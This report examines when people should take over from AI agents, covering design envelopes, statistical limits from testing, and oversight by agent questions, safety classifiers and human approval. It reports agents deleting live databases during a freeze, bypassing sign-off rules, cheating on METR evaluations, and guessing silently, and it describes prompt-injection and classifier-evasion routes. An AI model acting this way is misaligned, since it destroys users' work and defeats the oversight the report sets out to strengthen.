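# Taking over from an AI agent: when a person should step in and what it costs

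## What it means to take over from an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that change things in the world. In a takeover, a person stops the agent and does the remaining work, or the critical part of it, directly. The person may step in because the agent is stuck, because they would rather finish by hand, or because of an urgent problem, such as the agent deleting the wrong files. Takeovers take up working time, and so does keeping somebody ready for them, so anyone who runs agents has to decide when a person should step in.

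Researchers define "agent" slightly differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user has specified. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) requires only that an AI system have tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action. This section focuses on that loop, which a small invented task can illustrate.

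Someone asks an agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week and tell a colleague about the change. The agent reads the calendar, finds Tuesday morning free, and picks a ten o'clock slot on the clinic's booking page. Then it cancels the Thursday appointment, books the new one, reads the confirmation and emails the colleague. The agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, rather than following a sequence written beforehand. If another patient takes the Tuesday slot just after the agent cancels Thursday, the agent finds this out when it reads the next result, and it has to choose again while the person has no appointment.

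### Five ways to step in

A person watching this task can intervene in several ways, though people don't distinguish them in everyday speech. These interventions differ in who does the next piece of work and whether the agent can resume.

| | In the dentist task | Who does the next piece of work? | Can the agent resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent proposes to cancel Thursday and waits for a yes | The agent, once the person allows it | Yes |
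| Interruption | The person pauses the agent to mention that mornings are bad | The agent, with the new information | Yes |
| Override | The person strikes out Tuesday and puts in Wednesday | The agent, from the changed decision | Yes |
| Takeover | The person stops the agent and phones the clinic | The person | Only if the person hands the task back |
| Shutdown | The person ends the run and withdraws the agent's access | Nobody, until someone picks the task up | No, someone would have to start a new run |

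People most often confuse takeover with override. In an override, a person cancels or replaces one decision and the agent may then continue, so responsibility for the rest of the task stays where it was. Car engineers make a similar distinction. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) excludes automatic emergency braking from driving automation because the brakes act only for a moment and the driver's role is the same before and after. The distinction is less clear when a person replaces every decision an agent makes, since that person is doing the job slowly through the agent and might as well take over.

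A takeover also needs two transfers that an override doesn't. The handover passes the task from the agent to the person, and the handback, if there is one, returns it. A shutdown includes neither, which is its weakness. If the person shuts the agent down just after it has cancelled Thursday's appointment, the agent can do no more harm, but the appointment is gone and no one is working on getting another. The person wanted a safe state, meaning a condition in which the work can be left while nobody is acting on it. The task left that state when the agent cancelled the appointment and won't return to it until a new one is booked.

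All five options assume that the person is there in time. Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, and in several of the best-known ones the person was not. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it after the deletion was complete. Wang and colleagues report that in the same year Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent, so they had no chance to approve or interrupt what it did.

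Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that a person's ability to see, stop and undo a failure depends heavily on how much the agent completes between one point of human involvement and the next. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model on the same task can leave a person with many chances to intervene or none. Their evidence is limited to incidents that reached the press and then a public repository, so it can show how agents fail people but not how often.

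### The design envelope

It helps to ask whether an agent was made for a task before asking whether it is doing the task badly. An agent's design envelope is the set of tasks, inputs, permissions, amounts and conditions for which its makers built and tested it. The dentist agent's envelope might include one calendar, one clinic's booking page and short emails to colleagues. Paying the clinic a cancellation fee would be outside it, even if the agent had access to a bank card and could probably make the payment.

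The idea comes from engineering and is well developed in automated driving, where an "operational design domain" is the set of specific conditions under which a driving system is meant to operate. The term belongs to the SAE International document mentioned above, usually known as J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises a draft United Nations regulation under which manufacturers must describe this domain, including geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation also obliges manufacturers to monitor performance continuously once the vehicles are on the road and to fit equipment that records safety-relevant data.

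Declared limits are useful only if something happens when the vehicle reaches them. According to the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle can operate safely by itself inside the defined conditions and detect when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. If the developer can't demonstrate enough safety inside the limits, the remedy is to tighten them.

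In J3016, "fallback" means the response to a system failure or to an exit from the domain, and the levels differ in who must provide it. At Level 3 a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, while at Level 4 the system can mitigate the risk without a human driver. In an example from SAE International's 2021 edition of the document, a Level 3 vehicle may stop in its lane if the person fails to respond. An AI agent is like the Level 3 vehicle if its owner relies on a person to take over when it cannot continue. The owner must then pay the standby cost, which is the cost of keeping a competent person available whether or not a takeover ever occurs.

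It isn't always clear whether stopping in a lane counts as safe. A commentary on J3016 from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes three Level 4 vehicles that do so. One breaks its driveshaft in heavy traffic and can't reach the shoulder. Another reaches a road blocked by a blizzard. A third hits a deer, loses its sensors and can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. For the first two, stopping in the lane is the best outcome any driving system could reach. The third vehicle still runs and the shoulder is still there, so its driving system has failed, even though it did the best it could with its remaining capabilities.

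The commentary therefore proposes two terms. The attainable condition is what this system can reach with its present faults. The expected condition is what a system in working order should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. Without the second term, a system that can only stop in its lane would always meet the standard, because the standard would be whatever the system manages. The same distinction applies to agents. "The agent stops when it is unsure" describes the attainable condition. Whether stopping leaves the work in a safe state depends on the work. In the dentist task, stopping between cancelling and rebooking is like stopping a car in traffic.

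The analogy with driving is limited because a driver can see snow, and a map can mark where the approved roads end. People give agents open-ended requests in ordinary language, and a request can drift out of the envelope without anything looking different on the screen. The people who run an agent therefore need triggers, which are observable conditions, fixed in advance, under which a person steps in. Telling someone to keep an eye on the agent doesn't set a trigger, because it doesn't name a condition for stepping in, such as the agent reaching a payment.

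### How people supervise agents

Engineers studied how people oversee automated machines long before language models existed. In supervisory control, a field associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and intervenes when necessary, while the machine handles moment-to-moment control. Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. At some levels in between, the computer waits for approval or allows a short time for a veto. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, further divided the work by function, so that a designer can automate gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out to different degrees. The dentist agent, for example, might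 read the calendar freely but need approval before it cancels anything. The three researchers also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing it. The person who used to make the booking now watches the agent make it, and people who only watch become less ready to act. Much of this applies to AI agents, but Wang and colleagues caution that the older research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while the user of an AI agent may have no training.

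There is still little evidence on how people supervise agents. The most detailed comes from a study published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its programming agent, and from the interface other firms use to build Claude into their products. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the interface it could see only single actions, in a sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by the model).

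Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still paying attention. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each step beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

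That reading is plausible, but the data do not prove it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default setting pushes newcomers toward approving every action. A higher rate of interruption also does not show that people interrupt at the right moments. Researchers have separately tested how well people judge the actions they are asked to approve, and a later section covers that work.

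The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic found that 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and only 11% were to request approval before an action. Supervising an agent takes less effort when it asks than when the user has to notice the problem, but these figures cover only the times it did ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

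People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), after which it could continue. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% of cases the person had received enough help to proceed alone, and in another 7% the person wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or releasing the result. The person clearly took over the next piece of work only in these last two groups, which total 14%, and most of those cases look like a planned division of labour rather than a rescue. In this product, stepping in mostly means correcting the agent and letting it continue. Emergency takeovers are rarer, and the study provides little information about how they go.

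In the data from other firms' products, human involvement fell as the work became harder. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some form of human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Both figures come from Claude's classifications. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the shares with a person involved are upper bounds.

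It is unclear how far these numbers generalize. They describe one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the wider sample. Code is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run it and see whether it works before releasing it, whereas a payment or a medical record can't be tested this way. Anthropic has since published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions running to April 2026, which extends the period covered but only for the same product.

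Anthropic concludes from its findings that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Zou and colleagues start from the opposite worry, that full autonomy is premature for systems that still invent facts and misread vague instructions. They want people to take control in high-stakes or sensitive cases. Neither group wants a person to do everything or nothing, and Wang and colleagues likewise ask for controls between full delegation and full manual work. All of them leave open when, during a task, the person should act.

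### Two ways to be wrong

A person deciding whether to take over can make two mistakes. The first is to step in when the agent would have succeeded. Suppose the clinic's page loads slowly, the agent appears to hang, and the person stops it and phones the clinic. The agent might have finished within a minute. It might even have made an error and corrected it by continuing, which is called self-recovery. Instead, the person has spent ten minutes on the phone and may end up with two bookings. The second mistake is to leave the agent alone when it would have failed, and to find out on Tuesday morning that there is no appointment.

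A person who steps in more readily will take over unnecessarily more often but miss fewer of the agent's failures. They can reduce both mistakes only by getting better at telling when the agent will fail. If they can't, whether they should step in depends on how likely the agent is to fail and how bad each mistake would be. The takeover threshold is the probability of failure above which taking over is a better choice than letting the agent continue. It will be lower for an agent that moves large sums of money than for one that books dental appointments.

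People are more likely to learn that they wrongly left an agent alone than that they took over needlessly. When someone wrongly leaves an agent alone, the damage usually shows up eventually, and somebody asks why no one intervened. A needless takeover is hard to detect because once the person has done the work, nobody finds out what the agent would have done. For example, Anthropic could count how often people interrupted Claude Code and sort their reasons, but it couldn't tell how many of the agents that seemed to be hanging were about to finish.

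## Setting the limits within which the agent may work

Before the agent starts, the people who deploy it can decide which work it may do alone and where a person must step in, and write both down as a design envelope. This also gives them a rough idea of how often the agent will fail and how much harm one failure can do, which they need to set a takeover threshold. A usable entry in the envelope has a limit, some evidence for setting it there, and a trigger that calls in a person when the agent reaches it. "Routine cases only" is a poor entry because people can disagree about whether a case is routine.

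### Writing the envelope item by item

| Item | Evidence that sets the limit | Trigger at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | Test results for each type separately | A request that matches no type on the list |
| Inputs | The range of inputs in the tests | A format, language or sender that the tests did not include |
| Permissions | The access that successful test runs actually used | Any attempt to use something else |
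| Amount at stake | The largest loss the owner can bear on one action | An action above that amount |
| Rate of action | How many actions a person could check or undo after an alert | More actions in an hour than that number |
| Duration | The length of task at which the agent succeeds often enough, and the running times of successful tests | A longer task, or a run that outlasts the successful ones |
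| Reversibility | A rehearsal in which somebody undoes the action | A step that nobody has rehearsed undoing |

People often give an agent too much access because it saves trouble at the start. It is safer to log which tools and records the agent uses in successful tests, then grant access only to those. The agent that books dentist appointments would keep access to the calendar, the booking page and email, but not to the bank card.

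The limits on the amount per action and the number of actions per hour have to be set together. The most a faulty agent can misdirect is the amount per action, times the actions per hour, times the hours until a person stops it. For example, a hypothetical agent limited to $5,000 per payment and 30 payments an hour can misdirect at most $75,000 if a person stops it after half an hour. With no limit on its rate, the same agent could send one payment a second and misdirect $9 million in that time.

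People tend to assume that they can undo an action, so somebody should rehearse the reversal by restoring the backup or recalling the payment. They should also time it, because many actions are reversible only for a while.

### How test results become a limit

If an agent handles 300 test cases without a failure, the tests put an upper bound on its failure rate but don't show that the rate is zero. An agent that fails once in 500 cases would often pass all 300.

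If the agent fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. If the agent failed on 1% of cases or more, it would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

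Three hundred clean trials can barely rule out a 1% failure rate, at which an agent that repairs 200 payments a day would make two mistakes a day. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same case are not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the outcome therefore depended on the task. A team that runs 50 payments six times each has 300 runs, but it may learn little more than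 it would from running each payment once. In the extreme case where the payment alone decides the outcome, n is 50 and the bound is 6%.

For a similar reason, a team that repairs the agent after each failure and then reruns the same 300 cases needs fresh cases before it can use the formula. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If all 300 payments came from one bank, the test gives little evidence of how the agent will handle payments from a second bank with different rejection codes.

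A clean trial must also be a real success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. The same problem could arise with payments if the test counts a repair as successful whenever the bank accepts the payment, because an agent can then pass by sending the money to any valid account. The test must also check the payee and the amount.

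### How long a task the agent can manage

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how long a task agents can handle. METR has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

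METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* that cites METR's report. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore cut the task length by a factor of more than five.

Those minutes are out of date. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new suite of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. Newer models have since reached the limit of what METR can measure reliably. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has probably stayed about the same, though, because METR finds very similar trends for both.

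An agent that fails one time in five is still too unreliable for most unsupervised work. Extending the same curve to 99% success would put GPT-5's horizon at roughly half a minute, but this is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The shape of the curve at that end is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly the same for tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. If this holds for an owner's own tasks, cutting the limit from 30 minutes to five would barely improve the agent's reliability, and the owner would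 do better to restrict the types of task.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent should run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't justify letting an agent run for two hours. The agent needs one limit on the length of task that people may give it, measured in human working time, and another on how long it may run before somebody checks on it.

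Reliability also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. These are the company's estimates of its own product, but they show why an envelope needs a separate limit for each type of task, since one based on the average would have been too strict for monitoring and far too generous for writing that code.

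Even a short task may need a person if it calls for judgement. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update included longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

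Some critics think the horizons are misleading even for ordinary technical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can manage in real research are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. METR partly agrees. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. A published horizon can help an owner decide what to test first, but the owner should base the limit on tests of the agent on their own work.

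### Actions that nobody can stop in time

A limit on amount or duration relies on a person being able to respond before the damage is complete. Sometimes nobody can, as when Replit's agent deleted a database. In a message that Wang and colleagues quote, the agent admitted to acting "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The freeze was an instruction, and the agent evidently still had the access needed to delete the data.

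An AI agent reportedly took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, an American company that provides software to car rental firms. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* is an opinion piece about the case by an executive at Commvault, a data-protection company with an interest in such stories. He writes that the agent was trying to complete its task and that nobody suspects an outside attacker. Someone watching the screen would have had only those nine seconds to read the command, realise that it pointed at live data and stop it before the database and backups were gone.

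The backups matter because whether an action can be undone depends on the system around it. Deleting a database is only a nuisance if a recent copy is stored where the agent can't reach it. At PocketOS the agent could delete both the database and its backups, so the backups gave no protection against it.

People had time to respond during the thirteen-hour outage involving Amazon's agent Kiro, but by then they could only shorten it. The precaution is the same whether one blames the agent for bypassing the sign-off rule or whoever let it inherit an engineer's access. The agent needs its own, narrower access, and the system that carries out the change has to block it until somebody has signed off.

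An irreversible action therefore needs a block or an approval beforehand. A block suits actions that the task never requires, such as deleting a supplier's record to correct a payment, and an approval suits those it sometimes requires. Some actions can also be made reversible. The dentist agent could book Tuesday before cancelling Thursday, and a payment can wait in a queue for an hour before it is sent.

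Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the American agency announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They tell operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to match the safeguards to the class. They want human approval before high-impact actions, with checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. An agent that misjudged an action as harmless would not ask for approval.

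The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, under credentials that expire when the job is complete. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The system should check each request as it arrives, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was checked only at startup. The agencies list unintentionally inheriting a role as one way agents end up with too much access, and Kiro's case fits that description.

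In one of their invented scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. A limit on task types would not have prevented this, since approving payments was the agent's job. Narrower access would have given the attacker less to use, and a separate approval for large payments could have caught some of the attacker's payments.

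The agencies' advice is stricter than many businesses will want. They say organisations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Read strictly, that would rule out an agent with any power over payments. An owner who goes ahead anyway should try to keep the agent's work low-risk by limiting it to small payments, delaying each one before the money leaves, and giving the agent no control over where the money goes. The agencies don't specify the payment limit or the length of the delay, so the owner has to decide both.

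### An envelope for repairing rejected payments

A company's bank might reject 200 of its outgoing payments a day (all figures in this example are invented). Some lack a reference, and others have an account number in the wrong format or an outdated branch code. An agent reads each rejection notice, corrects the payment and resubmits it.

The company tests the agent on past rejections for which it knows the correct repair. The agent makes no mistakes in 600 cases of missing references, 300 of badly formatted account numbers and 60 of outdated branch codes. The upper bounds on its failure rate are 0.5%, 1% and 5% respectively. Pooling all 960 cases would give a bound of about 0.3% but hide how little the company knows about branch codes. With ten branch-code repairs a day, a 5% failure rate would mean one mistake every two days, so the company requires approval for these repairs.

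| Item | Limit | Evidence | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task types | References and account-number formats alone; branch codes with approval | 600, 300 and 60 clean tests | Any other reason for rejection: a person takes over |
| Inputs | Standard notices from one bank, in one currency | All tests used these | An unknown code, an attachment or a message from a supplier: a person takes over |
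| Permissions | Read supplier records; edit three fields of a rejected payment; resubmit it. Access expires daily | Log of successful tests | Any refused request: the agent stops and a person checks |
| Amount | $5,000 per payment, $150,000 a day | Losses the company can bear | A larger payment: approval. Daily total reached: the agent stops |
| Rate | 30 payments an hour | A person can check 30 waiting payments in time | The 31st payment in an hour: the agent stops |
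| Duration | Ten minutes and two attempts per payment | The slowest successful test took four minutes | Either limit reached: a person takes over that payment |
| Reversibility | Every repaired payment waits 60 minutes before it leaves | Staff cancelled waiting payments in a rehearsal | Changing a supplier's bank details or deleting a record: blocked |

The waiting time gives a person a chance to act before payments are sent. Suppose the agent starts making mistakes, an alert goes out at once and somebody stops the agent within 30 minutes. Up to 15 bad payments, worth at most $75,000, are then waiting, and none has been sent. If nobody notices for three hours, the payments from the first two hours have been sent. Without a daily total, that could be 60 payments worth $300,000. The daily total stops the agent at $150,000 even if no one is watching.

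Under these limits, the agent may repair a $3,200 payment whose account number is missing its leading zeros. A $12,000 payment with the same mistake goes to a person for approval. If a supplier writes that it has changed banks and asks for payment to a new account, a person takes over, whatever the amount. Someone has to judge whether the message is genuine, and none of the 960 tests measured the agent's ability to do that. Financial law may also limit such work.

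The company can widen the agent's limits as evidence accumulates. The six agencies recommend this gradual deployment, including a return to less autonomy after failures. To lower the branch-code bound from 5% to 1%, the company needs 240 more clean cases, which takes 24 working days at ten cases a day. If each approval takes a person three minutes at $80 an hour, the approvals take 12 hours and cost $960. A case counts as a trial only if the approver checks the repair against the bank's current list of codes.

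The 960 clean trials also stop supporting the limits when the agent changes, because a new model, tool or set of instructions may fail on cases that the old version handled. The company should then require approval for every repair until it has tested the new version.

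## Noticing that the agent needs a person

Software can enforce limits on amount, rate and duration because this only requires counting, but many failures stay within those limits. Suppose the agent that repairs rejected payments copies the account number of a supplier with a similar name. The payment is for $3,200, the number has the right format and the hourly count is normal, so no trigger fires. The money goes to the wrong company unless somebody finds the mistake during the payment's 60-minute wait.

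The agent might ask for help, an automatic check might flag its action, or a person watching might notice a problem. The three use different information, so they miss different problems.

| Source of alarm | What it has to go on | What it tends to miss | How a miss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | The request, and whatever the agent has read so far | Gaps that the agent has filled with a wrong assumption | Work that looks finished but rests on a guess |
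| An automatic check | The proposed action, and the records its designers supply | Harmful actions that look routine or authorised | No alert, and a log entry for an allowed action |
| A person watches | Knowledge of what the work is for | Small errors, and errors late in a long series of approvals | A quick approval, often a confident one |

### When the agent asks for help

A request for help is the most convenient signal that an agent needs a person, because the agent stops before acting and the person learns what the agent needs. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's questions leave out the times it should have asked but didn't. To find out whether an agent asks when it should, researchers remove information from a task and see whether the agent asks for it.

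*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for missing information in 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but 4% to 24% when they had to work out what to ask.

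These tasks exaggerate the problem, since Trinh and colleagues kept only those that agents could hardly ever solve by guessing. But they do show what the failure looks like from outside. The agent fills the gap with an assumption and delivers something plausible, without reporting an error.

Making an agent ask all its questions before it starts can leave many gaps unresolved. In one test, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11% when it had the task description but no access to the database. Most of the gaps became apparent only once the agent was working with the data.

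Newer models have similar trouble. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 web tasks worded by simulated users, who could leave out requirements. The agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the users' versions. They could ask up to five questions per task, but only 24% of their 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for but got it wrong, and an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake has no reason to ask about it.

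Anthropic says it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing, while trying not to make it stop at every possible question. An owner who doesn't want to rely on such training can make the agent's request for help depend on something countable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that take their questions to the same person. Each agent can search the records for a missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. Once an agent runs out of other work, the number of failed searches determines whether it should search again or ask. Having more independent work can make it better to ask sooner, presumably because the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, but this also increases the demand on the person.

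The payments agent's limit of two attempts per payment is a trigger of this kind. Reaching the limit brings in a person even if the agent would have kept trying.

### What an automatic check can catch

An automatic check can examine thousands of actions without getting tired. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model with instructions to allow or block each action) replaces the approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and making edits inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Everything else goes through a fast filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again with longer reasoning.

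Anthropic tried the filter on 10,000 actions from its own staff's use of Claude Code. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4% but also let through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of the agent's tools, because they may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

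In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, reports a higher rate of misses than Anthropic did, particularly because of file edits that the classifier never examined.

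A check on the payments agent that examined only the format of account numbers would also miss the mix-up between two suppliers. To catch it, the check would have to compare the account number with the supplier's record.

### People and the check on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the decision, mainly an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved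 it, and no dangerous command ran.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 110 commands that both allowed. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six of them and raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

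People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not account for the whole decline, because the testers who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click through them quickly.

Anthropic then studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Anthropic counted harm graded 7 or higher, about the level of deleting rows from a live database, if the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

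Two outside companies also tested the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the check works, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

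All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product, which it published to justify a change it was already making. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval did them no harm. Developers with their own database at risk might read more carefully, but to match the check they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

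The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because it includes only flagged ones. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented rates), flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would be slightly safer by this measure. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates needed to check this. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who used it may have been doing different work.

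Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He also describes an attack he doubts any such check could stop, in which a software package tells the agent to fetch a second package that steals data. Fetching a package is an ordinary step in running tests.

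Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). That advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless people review such changes under better conditions than the testers had.

### Why people miss things

Approval fatigue occurs when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention when they can see the whole job and the choice feels like theirs. In a separate analysis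 of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of planning decisions and only 20% of execution decisions.

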